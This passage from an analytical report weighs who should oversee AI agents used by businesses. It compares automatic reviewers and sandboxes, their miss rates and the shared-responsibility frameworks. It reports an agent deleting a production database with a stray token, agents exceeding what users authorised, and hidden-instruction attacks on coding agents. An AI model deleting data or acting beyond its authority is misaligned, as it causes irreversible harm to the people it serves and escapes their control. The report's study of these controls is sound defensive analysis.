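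These companies benefit when executives worry, so their numbers may overstate the problem. The interviews at the twelve companies suggest that few firms have needed the full set of controls yet, because few have let agents act alone. A count of firms that check every tool call, or that have rehearsed a shutdown, would measure readiness better than any of these surveys.

### Firms without the staff

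A small online shop is unlikely to employ anyone who can build a policy gateway, and even less likely to have someone monitoring it on weekends. Large firms struggle too. Practitioners interviewed by Elsayed and Jones said that deployers can find it difficult to maintain human oversight of every agent and its decisions.

The Observer essay replies that large banks, health systems and retailers could agree on common minimum terms for AI vendors, within the limits of competition law. The terms would include independent test results, access to evidence after an incident, and corrective action when an agreed control fails. Vendors would build to those terms, and smaller customers would benefit without negotiating. This could well work for common protections. But it gives up part of the view that adopting firms should own oversight, because the small shop would then rely on controls that a vendor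 built to a bank's requirements, and those controls would not include the shop's rule about replacement parcels.

A small firm can also delegate less. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. A shop without a gateway can let the agent draft refunds and have staff issue them, though this saves less labour. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that close supervision turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". Delegating less still seems the sounder reply, since the shop can do it without anyone else's cooperation. But firms without engineers would have to give up much of what agent vendors are selling them.

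### A model the firm cannot inspect or fix

Nadella concedes that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or particular weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An adopting firm is in a worse position than the provider because it often cannot see inside the model or retrain it. If a shop's refund agent keeps confusing two similar order numbers, the shop can refuse the wrong refunds one at a time but cannot stop the agent from confusing the numbers.

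Cognizant replies that a firm can contain a model without understanding it. Training is meant to make the model itself behave well, while containment uses outside controls to limit the damage when it doesn't. Similarly, Barings needed somebody other than Leeson to settle his trades, whether or not it understood his motives.

The reply works for errors that can be caught with a written rule, such as a refund for a delivered parcel. It works much less well when the agent does a permitted task badly. Suppose the agent emails a customer to say that the shop owes her nothing, when the carrier lost her parcel. A gateway that checks payments would miss this error because the email involves no payment, and checking every sentence in every email would require something close to another model. The shop could have staff read the emails or switch to a better model, but the model's provider usually decides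 whether to retrain it to make fewer such mistakes.

Nadella's proposals also depend on providers. He calls it "non-negotiable" that models show their written reasoning, though he warns that this reasoning does not reliably show how a model reached its output. He also wants timely disclosure when systems fail, including implementation details that change how agents behave while they run. Microsoft can bargain for these things, but a shop with a monthly subscription has to take what its vendor provides.

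## The view that AI vendors should build oversight in

A shop that subscribes to an AI agent depends mostly on the controls that come with it. Some people conclude that the vendor should build in reliable protection against the agent's errors and switch it on for everyone, so that even customers who never open the settings have it.

Ted Miracco, chief executive of the security company Approov, takes a similar position in remarks that Global Security Mag published in September 2026. He wants AI companies to be legally and financially responsible for misuse of their products, because safety could then become "a foundational feature rather than an afterthought". Miracco is mainly worried about criminals attacking banks and infrastructure, but the same incentive could apply to errors such as an agent deleting the wrong database. Four of the other security specialists in the article instead say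 that firms should control the agents they use.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, partly agrees with this view. After the deletion, he wrote that an agent vendor's written instructions to the model "cannot be the only safety layer". But he wanted enforcement in the API and the token system, which belong to the platform provider. Most of his other demands, including separate backups and published recovery times, would also be up to a company like Railway to meet.

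### The argument

An agent vendor decides what its agent may do by default. These defaults matter because users loosen controls that annoy them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written rules that let some system commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

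OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run any command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. One user's settings always allowed the agent to launch another copy of itself with no restrictions. Small businesses will probably be no more careful than staff at an AI laboratory.

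The vendor can also learn from many customers' mistakes, while a single firm sees only its own. Anthropic's list of actions that Claude Code blocks by default has grown from more than twenty entries when the company first described it to more than forty in the current documentation. One entry, which few firms would think of before they needed it, covers the forced deletion of a folder that the command identifies only by a variable, when nothing in the conversation shows what the variable stands for.

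A vendor that finds a fault can fix it for all its customers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of artificial attacks that had got past Claude Code's automatic reviewer, a second AI model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks Anthropic had never had access to, and it caught about half of those it had previously missed. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This combined figure slightly overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to strengthen the reviewer.

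Oversight built by the vendor also spares customers from each building their own. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who had started building his own reviewer. It sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90%, and passed anything sensitive to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released its version.

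The last part of the argument is that a company that advertises unattended work can reasonably be expected to supply something that checks the work as it happens. Anthropic promotes its reviewer as a way to leave models running for hours on large tasks, and Vorwerck writes that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

### What coding agents come with

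Coding agents have two main kinds of built-in control. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and networks a command can reach, whatever the command is for. An automatic reviewer checks what a proposed action would do and whether the user asked for it. Codex starts with a sandbox and Claude Code starts with a reviewer, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

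| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer | On in new interactive sessions | Off as of May 2026, until a user or firm selects it |
| Sandbox | Off until someone turns it on | On, with writing limited to the project folder and no network access |
| Who answers approval requests | The reviewer, or the user after repeated blocks | The user, unless someone has selected the reviewer |
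| What the firm can add | Lists of trusted systems, and rules that always block or always ask | Its own section of the reviewer's policy |
| What administrators can do | Switch the reviewer off for everyone | Restrict which kind of reviewer people may use |

When an agent proposes an action, Claude Code first applies any rules the customer has written. It then lets the agent read files and edit the project folder without review, and sends most other actions to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A firm can also attach a hook, a program of its own that runs before a tool call and can approve the call or require a person to decide.

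By default, the reviewer blocks releases to production, mass deletion of cloud storage, and deletion of stored data the agent did not create, unless the user has specifically asked for the action.

Either Codex or Claude Code might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. With Codex's default settings, the agent could still have read the stray Railway token. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* says that files containing keys may remain readable elsewhere on the machine. But the sandbox would have blocked the request to Railway until someone approved it. Claude Code's reviewer, under its current rules, should have blocked the deletion of storage the agent had not created. But PocketOS was using Anthropic's model through Cursor, and the reviewer is part of Claude Code. Customers who use the model through another company's agent get that company's controls instead.

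Vendors also change their defaults. Anthropic released the reviewer as an optional research preview, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and by late November for interactive sessions on nearly all plans. (Automated runs with nobody at the keyboard still start without it, and Claude Code refuses any action in them that needs approval unless the firm has arranged a way to give it.)

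Vendors can loosen a rule for every customer as quickly as they can tighten one, and some defaults have become looser. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early account of the reviewer, lists sending code directly to a project's main branch, the version a team treats as current, among the blocked actions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reviewer now allows this. At a firm that releases software automatically from its main branch, the change could go live without anyone approving it, unless the firm has protected the branch or added a rule that requires a person's approval.

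Customers do not always want the vendor to choose for them. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub started adding its AI reviewer, Copilot, to proposed code changes in projects that turned on a feature called Code Quality. It reversed this less than three weeks later, after customers said that adding a reviewer should be their choice (GitHub, 2026). GitHub was more cautious in September, when it let Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires, but kept this off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

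Each review by a built-in control uses extra computation, which either the vendor or its customers must pay for. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the reviewer in August 2026. Enterprise customers may still pay for separate review calls, but not when Anthropic's servers do the review as part of the session's ordinary requests. OpenAI counts Codex's automatic reviews towards the customer's usage.

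### How often the reviewers are wrong

In Anthropic's tests, an early version of its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

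These results partly reflect a choice about how cautious to be. The reviewer's fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged calls and removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Someone editing a website would probably accept this trade-off. A bank whose agent works near payment records might prefer the extra interruptions, but Anthropic gives both the same two stages.

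In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of the automatic reviewer with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer protecting a live database would probably do better. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas judging the 52 real cases required working out what the user had meant.

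Anthropic also has some evidence from real customers. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, which limits how much a vendor can learn from its customers' failures in general.

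In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs attacked agents with hidden instructions to do something harmful, running 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depended more on its controls. The share of attacks that succeeded against it fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

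OpenAI's own tests of Auto-review used different measures. Trębacz and colleagues found that it approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had themselves approved. The reviewer therefore rarely blocks actions that users accept, but the test would have counted its approval as correct even if a user had carelessly approved a dangerous command. It also denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. This result is better than Anthropic's on its 52 cases, but it is weak evidence that Auto-review is the better reviewer, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected its own from real sessions.

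A stress test of Claude Code, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced a much less favourable result. The test used 128 versions of four routine tasks, such as cleaning up old code branches and cancelling a job, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Another Claude model, with some human checking, judged that 142 of the agent's 253 actions went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Code had let 115 of those 142 through, or 81%.

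The test concentrated on ambiguous instructions, so 81% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in normal use. The test does show that some actions that should be caught never reach the reviewer, a gap that may not be visible in Anthropic's figures. BestHub gives a miss rate of 70.3% among the actions that did reach it, which implies that 51 of the 115 missed actions did not, and a better reviewer would not have caught those. Claude Code presumably allows such actions without review, as it does edits in the project folder.

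### A confirmation step from AWS

AWS has added approval steps to its coding agents after releasing them. In 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Amazon Q Developer run harmful commands. Some of these used ordinary file-searching tools, which the agent could run without asking. According to *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro*, an AWS security bulletin from October 2025, a version released on 17 July requires a person to confirm such commands. A version released twelve days later added confirmation for two network tools that an attacker could use to leak information.

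AWS also fixed a related flaw in Kiro that had let hidden instructions run code without confirmation in both of its modes, Autopilot and Supervised. The new version requires confirmation in Supervised mode, but apparently not in Autopilot.

Each fix protected every customer who installed it, as supporters of vendor-built oversight would hope. But the bulletin credits outside researchers with finding the flaws, so the vendor's wide view of its customers doesn't seem to have revealed them.

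In the same bulletin, AWS recommends that customers evaluate and add security controls suited to their own environments. It refers them to its shared responsibility models, which describe how security duties are divided between AWS and the customer. This advice is sensible even with the new gates, because AWS can make an agent ask a question, but the person who answers it works for the customer and may not read it. The December outage, two months after the bulletin, involved Kiro, which Amazon says asks for authorisation by default.

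### What the vendor doesn't know

A built-in control covers only the vendor's own agent. If a firm uses both Claude Code and Codex, they may handle the same action differently. Claude Code's default rules allow a command that only fetches a web page, while Codex's sandbox blocks it until someone approves it. The firm has to maintain a separate set of rules for each agent.

The vendor also has to guess what the firm wants. Claude Code's reviewer initially treats only the project folder and its linked code repositories as trusted. Anthropic tells customers to list their other trusted repositories, storage and web domains, because the reviewer otherwise blocks routine work involving them.

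A list of trusted systems does not help with an unclear instruction. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer might take this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The vendor has therefore not been able to fix at least this fault once for everybody.

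A vendor's reviewer would also allow the shop's refund for a parcel that staff have already replaced, because the refund matches the support manager's instruction. The reviewer would catch the mistake only if the shop had connected its own records and explained what they mean.

Customers can tell Claude Code's reviewer about limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The reviewer looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action. But when a conversation grows too long for the model, the software shortens it, which can remove the message stating a limit. Anthropic therefore advises customers who need certainty to write a fixed rule, and only the customer knows which rules it needs.

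The vendor is also checking its own product. Claude Code's reviewer is by default another Anthropic model, and OpenAI uses one of its own models to review Codex. Backslash Security, a security company, thinks Anthropic's reviewer is almost certainly better than the human approval it replaces, but questions whether one AI model should guard another. Two models from the same company may misunderstand an instruction in the same way. A vendor that advertises long uninterrupted runs also has a commercial conflict of interest, because it decides how readily its reviewer interrupts them. In 2026 AI laboratories sometimes failed to keep their own agents within limits, and Eric Capuano of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that in one case the operators found out only afterwards.

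### How the vendors reply

Vendors address the worry about self-checking partly through how they design the reviewer. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. It also withholds the results of the agent's tool calls, because a file or web page might contain instructions meant to mislead the reviewer. Without this information, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user did not name, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

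By contrast, OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that receives relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look up missing information. This should help with the job number, but it exposes the reviewer to more text that an attacker could have written. OpenAI also publishes its default review policy, so outsiders can examine the rules, though they cannot inspect the model that applies them.

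Another reply is that critics compare the reviewer with careful manual approval, an ideal that few customers practise. Anthropic says its reviewer is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off permission checks, and accepts that it may be worse for anyone who carefully reads every request. This is a fair defence of shipping the reviewer, but a weaker one of making it the default, because a default also reaches careful customers. They would have to notice the change before they could switch back to manual approval.

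Neither vendor claims that its reviewer is enough on its own. OpenAI says Auto-review does not guarantee security and should complement a good sandbox, monitoring and the firm's own policy. Anthropic still recommends that customers personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Errors in those changes would be among the most damaging, so the vendors with the best-developed built-in reviewers still leave some of the most important checking to customers.

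Some customers in Anthropic's own promotional material add their own checks. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who turns the reviewer off and checks each command himself when he works on production systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens", he says. Gusto also sends its agents' MCP traffic through a gateway with its own restrictions, and engineers at Nuro block the most dangerous commands outright.

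The team that builds Claude Code also puts controls around the agent. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese news article, summarises Anthropic's account of how the team handles code, about 90% of which Claude writes. After automated tests and several AI reviews, a program sorts each change by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approver, ordinary product changes need one, and the riskiest need two. Anthropic's employees usually try new features before the public does, and the team can switch off a faulty feature without issuing a new release.

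Anthropic reports that the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it later had to reverse fell by over 40%. The team could sort its changes by risk because it knows which parts of its own code are the most dangerous to break. A customer that wanted the same arrangement would have to work out its own risk levels, since Anthropic cannot know, for example, which of a shop's files calculates refunds.

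## The view that duties should be divided by layer

A shop knows which of its files calculate refunds, and its agent vendor knows how the agent works, but neither can make the shop's cloud host wait before deleting a database. Some people therefore want each company to be responsible for the controls on the part of the system it runs. The idea comes from cloud computing, where providers and customers already divide security duties this way under the shared responsibility model.

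### The cloud model

*Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, part of AWS's manual for a platform on which customers run agents, divides responsibility in the usual terms. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and how much this includes depends on the service. According to SiliconANGLE, many early cloud customers misunderstood the division and assumed that a provider that held their data was also safeguarding it.

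Suppose a shop keeps its orders in the cloud. If it rents a bare virtual machine (infrastructure as a service), it installs and updates the operating system and database software itself. Under platform as a service, the provider runs the database, and the shop decides what to store and who may read it. Under software as a service, the shop buys a finished order-management product and manages little more than its accounts, settings and data.

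Some work stays with the customer even then. AvePoint's *The Microsoft 365 Shared Responsibility Model Explained* points out that Microsoft's service agreement recommends backing up Microsoft 365 data with another company's product. AvePoint sells backup products, so it has a reason to stress this, but anyone can check the claim against the agreement.

### What the cloud providers changed for AI

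AWS applies the same two definitions to its agent platform. According to its *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and customers respond to incidents on their own side. If a shop's agent mistakenly refunds 300 delivered parcels while AWS's servers are working normally, the shop is presumably responsible for responding.

Microsoft has written a version for AI with three layers. The AI platform runs the model and filters harmful inputs and outputs. The AI application is the product around the model, including its connections to data and other software. AI usage covers how people use the product, and includes access controls, staff training and the firm's policies. Duties generally fall on whoever performs the tasks in a layer, so the division depends on the service a firm uses, much as it does in the cloud. A firm that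 uses Copilot leaves most of the work to Microsoft, while separate Microsoft guidance says that one that builds its own model on Microsoft's servers manages the security of the model, the data and the application.

Microsoft has a separate responsibility model for agents and a product for managing them, Agent 365. According to SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, Microsoft supplies the monitoring, policy enforcement and audit records, while the adopting firm configures these controls, decides what its agents may do, and is responsible for the outcomes. Oracle similarly provides platform controls and leaves its customers to govern how agents access data, use tools and start workflows.

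Microsoft and Oracle drew up these divisions of duties themselves, and both leave the customer to decide how much freedom an agent should have. This is convenient for companies that sell the platform, but it is hard to see who else could decide, since the customer knows which errors its business can tolerate.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

CoSAI published a more detailed division, with five layers, in May 2026. Its announcement lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM as contributors (CoSAI, 2026), so this division too is largely the work of companies that sell technology.

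| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties listed by CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, regulation, decisions about where to use AI | Adopting firm |
| Information | Data that the AI system learns from, reads or keeps | Adopting firm, model provider |
| Application | The agent product, its tools and its safety controls | Application developer, agentic provider |
| Platform | Services that host and run the model | Cloud provider, model provider |
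| Model provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider |

CoSAI also defines eight roles, including some that other frameworks merge. An agentic provider supplies the software that lets a model plan and use tools, while an application developer builds a product with that software. An agent vendor such as Cursor may be both. A separate role covers the people inside a firm who set its AI rules and check that others follow them.

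The layers are too broad to have one owner each, so CoSAI breaks them into components and wants exactly one accountable party for each component. A chart shows who is accountable, responsible, supporting or uninvolved. In such charts, the responsible party usually does the work and the accountable party answers for it. For identity and access management, for example, the adopting firm is accountable and the cloud provider is responsible. For an application's safety systems, the application developer is accountable and the adopting firm is responsible.

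CoSAI illustrates the division with an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm. The agentic provider is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails on what the agent can agree to. The firm is accountable for the business rules behind those guardrails and for deciding when a person must step in. If the agent accepts forbidden terms, the firm can ask whether it failed to state the rule or the developer failed to enforce it.

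CoSAI divides monitoring among several parties. Agentic providers must supply reliable monitoring, application developers configure it, and the adopting firm watches how its agents use their tools. Monitoring records should include every tool call with its arguments, messages between agents, human interventions, and attempts to cross a boundary.

The adopting firm is accountable for having incident response procedures. The cloud provider has to notify customers of incidents on its platform and commit to how quickly it will do its part. Whoever owns a failed control is responsible for fixing it. But CoSAI does not name a party to lead the response when an incident spans several layers, although its framework is meant to settle that question in advance. Its appendix instead offers a prompt that a firm can give to a language model, together with the framework, to work out who owns detection,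 containment and eradication after an attack on a chatbot.

Recovery gets the least attention. The duty to fix a failed control covers repairing a guardrail, but not necessarily restoring what the agent destroyed, and none of the charts has a row for backup or rollback. CoSAI is much firmer about stopping agents. Application developers must build a way for people to intervene immediately, and adopting firms must set the policy for using it and train their staff. For the most independent agents, CoSAI calls for testing the shutdown control every month or after each deployment, but the framework includes no similar test for restoring data.

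Accountability also shifts as agents become more independent. CoSAI grades agents from level 0, which only provides information, to level 5, which makes decisions across several areas, with people reviewing them afterwards. The user or adopting firm answers for an agent's actions at levels 0 and 1. The application developer answers at levels 2 and 3, where people approve the agent's plans or watch it work. At levels 4 and 5, the agentic provider and the application developer share accountability, which breaks CoSAI's rule of one accountable party. These agents have the least supervision, so a clear owner would probably matter most for them.

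### Where CoSAI and Microsoft differ

Microsoft's general AI framework divides duties between only two parties, the customer and an AI provider. It gives little help in dividing the work among suppliers when a firm uses one company's agent, a second company's model and a third company's cloud. Microsoft treats the model as part of the platform, whereas CoSAI separates the three suppliers and gives the model provider its own layer, with duties such as publishing known weaknesses.

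Microsoft and CoSAI also assign duties differently. Microsoft usually makes whoever runs a component responsible for securing it. CoSAI separates doing the work from being accountable for it, so a firm can be accountable for access to a system even though the cloud provider runs the access controls. This gives the firm a reason to check those controls, but it may also leave the firm accountable for a choice of permissions it did not design.

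Neither one says who is responsible for recovery. Microsoft lists "respond" and "recover" among the stages of a complete security plan and warns that gaps could leave a firm unable to restore critical services quickly, but it does not say who should restore them.

### Who could have supplied the controls missing at PocketOS

In the PocketOS deletion, an agent used a stray token to delete a live database. Four companies were involved, so the incident is a good test of dividing duties by layer. The table lists six missing controls and what each company could have done to supply them.

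| Missing control | PocketOS (adopting firm) | Cursor (agent vendor) | Anthropic (model provider) | Railway (platform provider) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A token with narrow scope | Choose the narrowest token on offer | – | – | Offer tokens limited by type of action, and make the narrow choice obvious |
| No usable token within the agent's reach | Keep the token out of files the agent can open | Limit which files the agent can open | – | Make tokens expire quickly |
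| Confirmation before deletion | Force the agent's calls through a gateway | Hold the command for approval | – | Ask the customer through a separate channel |
| Delayed deletion | – | – | – | Wait 48 hours, as the dashboard already did |
| Separate backups | Keep a copy with another company | – | – | Stop a volume's deletion from spreading to its backups |
| An agent that stops and asks | Write project rules, which the agent may ignore | Add a reviewer that blocks doubtful actions | Train the model to ask when unsure | – |

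Railway could have supplied five of the six, and only it could have delayed the deletion. A debate between AI vendors and adopting firms leaves Railway out, because Railway neither sold the agent nor chose to use it.

The count does not measure blame, since some of these controls would have been easier to supply than others. Railway could not have known that its customer had left a token in an unrelated file, and PocketOS could have moved it in a minute. But Railway could easily have extended its dashboard's 48-hour delay to its API.

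Railway also had a warning on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, when another customer lost a production database through the same API command. The customer wrote on Railway's support forum that two storage volumes were in conflict and that they had deleted the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post is in the first person and does not mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately", and linked to documentation that described the deletion as permanent. A delay would have protected this customer too, because a platform's control works the same way whether a person or any company's agent sends the command.

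Platform controls can disrupt legitimate work. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts rely on Railway's API to carry out commands immediately. A confirmation sent to someone's phone could leave a script waiting all night. Delaying a deletion is much less disruptive because the script can continue while Railway keeps the data for two more days.

Abdelwahab now accepts many of the duties assigned to the platform provider. He writes that destructive actions should be reversible and that a token's scope should match its task. Railway already had a feature, Guardrails, that lets a customer's administrators switch off certain actions for other staff. When he wrote, it covered two kinds of public network access but not storage deletion, so PocketOS could not have used it to prevent the loss.

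Only some of Railway's customers blamed the platform. In the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, started by sungkhum, one commenter said that customers should be fine if they didn't leave a production key in a random file. Others wanted keys with narrower scopes. These positions are compatible, because either measure might have prevented the deletion and a sensible firm would want both.

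CoSAI's framework doesn't have an obvious place for Railway. CoSAI defines an AI platform provider as a company that supplies infrastructure or services for hosting, training or running AI models. Railway hosted PocketOS's database, but the model ran elsewhere. Railway could generously be read as the cloud provider in CoSAI's charts, which would make it responsible for the access controls and PocketOS accountable for them. But the charts would still assign nobody to delay deletions or protect the backups. A payment company that carries out an agent's refunds would be just as hard to place.

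### What promise theory adds

Promise theory offers a rule for dividing responsibility that covers companies like Railway. Its basic principle is that no party can make a promise on behalf of another. A party that receives a service or a request decides whether to accept it, so it is responsible for what it accepts. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) compares the recipient to a person deciding whether to catch a thrown ball. The theory began as a way to model CFEngine, a program that configures computers. Burgess applies it to AI agents after incidents in which some escaped containment.

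At PocketOS, the model received a description of the task and returned a delete command as text, so under this rule its provider is responsible for accepting the request and for the response. Cursor's software then ran the command. Burgess holds that the agent product controls whether to act on a model's output, however inappropriate that output is. Railway's API received the command next, and he holds the tool responsible for the access it allows. PocketOS, the user, had accepted both Cursor's product and Railway's service. Burgess says the product must protect the user from harm, but the user is ultimately responsible for relying on the whole chain.

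The rule also applies to backups. A party that depends on a service can accept the same service from several suppliers in case one fails, so PocketOS would have the duty to keep a second copy of the data.

Promise theory and the table both assign Railway part of the responsibility for what happened. Promise theory assigns more to PocketOS than the table does, because under it responsibility moves towards whoever ultimately relies on the service. CoSAI wants one accountable party for each component, while Burgess expects most disputes to end in a compromise and thinks a chain of many agents may have no single place where responsibility stops.

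His rule is most convincing when the receiver has a real choice. Cursor's software could have blocked the model's command, and Railway's API could have rejected Cursor's. PocketOS, however, could choose only among the tokens that Railway offered. By Crane's account, it also did not know what its token could do, which would make it hard to accept the risk knowingly. Burgess concedes that users often agreed to a supplier's terms long ago and "with only half a thought", but he still thinks the agreement makes safe use the customer's responsibility, apart from serious bugs.

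### Blame and the gaps between layers

Critics of shared responsibility worry that it gives each company an excuse. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* describes how this looks to a service provider that manages other firms' Microsoft software. The software vendor secures its platform, and the service provider secures the client's account. When the client's staff paste sensitive data into a public AI tool that neither company manages, the client says, "I thought you handled that".

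A provider can also add to the customer's work without changing the division of duties. Securosis, which analyses cloud security, accepts that customers own their configuration but criticises AWS for releasing new models on Bedrock with new data-retention terms and no warning. One setting applied to a customer's whole account, and lawyers and compliance staff had no time to consider it.

SoftwareOne questions whether firms are ready for the duties assigned to them. In its view, the cloud model works because firms know their duties and have built teams to perform them, with named owners and years of practice. It considers Microsoft's division of duties for agents reasonable but thinks firms should not accept it as settled. A firm that "owns the outcomes" can't perform that duty without staff who can read an agent's audit records.

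Some errors are hard to assign to any layer. SiliconANGLE argues that layers suit a technology stack, but that an agent's work is better described as a decision that passes from one company to the next. It traces the decision from the business's intent, through the authority given to the agent, to the action, its consequences and the recovery. An agent with approved access to customer records and permission to send email might send the records to the wrong person even though every layer's technical controls worked as designed.

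CoSAI makes the adopting firm accountable for the rules on what data an agent may use, and the application developer accountable for the safety systems that apply those rules. This division identifies who should improve the controls after an agent sends information to the wrong recipient, but not who should contact the recipient that day or who may restart the agent.

SiliconANGLE proposes that every handoff have a named owner, a record that nobody can alter, and an agreed order of recovery before the agent goes into production. Vendors would provide safe defaults, useful records and a way to restore their own products. Customers would be responsible for setting the goal, limiting the agent's authority and deciding whether to resume work. Both sides would agree in advance on approval thresholds and on how to preserve evidence and contain an incident. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security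 company CrowdStrike, told SiliconANGLE that his company already uses detailed written procedures, called runbooks, that state what it handles and what the customer must handle.

Supporters can reply to these critics that leaving the duties unwritten would be worse, because companies would still have reasons to blame each other and would have to argue about who does what while the damage spread. This reply seems right, though limited. If a firm asks its cloud host before an incident who would restore a database deleted through the API, and how quickly, it can still make its own backup if it dislikes the answer.

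The two Railway cases show that the effect of a written duty depends on its wording and on whether people read it. In the forum thread, the employee told the customer who lost a database on 13 April that the deletion was permanent, and did not mention the off-site disaster backups that Abdelwahab later said Railway keeps for every customer. PocketOS got its data back two days after it was deleted. A written duty to attempt recovery would have told both customers what they could ask for. But a written rule does little for someone who is trying to repair a broken database and has not read it. Railway had documented that the API deleted volumes permanently, and the first customer still lost the data.

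There is little evidence that written divisions reduce harm. CoSAI says that a clear division eliminates finger-pointing and speeds up vendors' responses, but gives no data for either claim. Its plan also requires a lot of work from the firms that adopt it. The plan allows 30 days for assessment and 90 for implementation, followed by a year of further work. It also includes a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers. A large bank could staff this committee easily, but a firm the size of PocketOS might have to give one person several of these roles.

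Microsoft's advice is easier for a small firm to follow. It recommends starting with finished products such as its own Copilot, which leave the customer with the fewest duties and need the least expertise. The firm would still have to find out who keeps a usable copy of its data.

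## Who can see an agent's error in time

A company can catch an agent's error only if it sees the error in time to act. How much time it has depends on the action. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, so an alert to a person would have come too late. If a payment company holds every refund for an hour, the shop has an hour to find the wrong ones.

### What each company records

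The shop's own gateway would wrongly allow a $60 refund for a lost parcel that staff had already replaced. Four companies have records relevant to such a refund.

| Company | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text sent to the model, the tool call the model returned, and the model's internal state | Whether the refund was right |
| Agent vendor | The trace | The shop's other records, such as parcels that staff sent by hand |
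| Platform provider (here the payment company) | The request, the credential and the payment itself | The instruction and the reason for the refund |
| Adopting firm (the shop) | Orders, replacement parcels and complaints | The trace, unless the agent product exports it |

Someone has to compare the payment with the record of the replacement to notice the mistake, and also needs the trace to find out why it happened. Usually no single company has all three.

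Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, accepts that a monitor with access to the model's internal state would beat one that only observes the agent's behaviour. The model provider has this access, but a firm that rents its model doesn't.

Current agent frameworks (the software kits for building agents) do not consistently generate the records firms need for monitoring, according to *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. For example, *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that customers of Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, can fetch only recent log entries, with no searchable history, traces or alerts for unexpected behaviour.

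### A common format for traces

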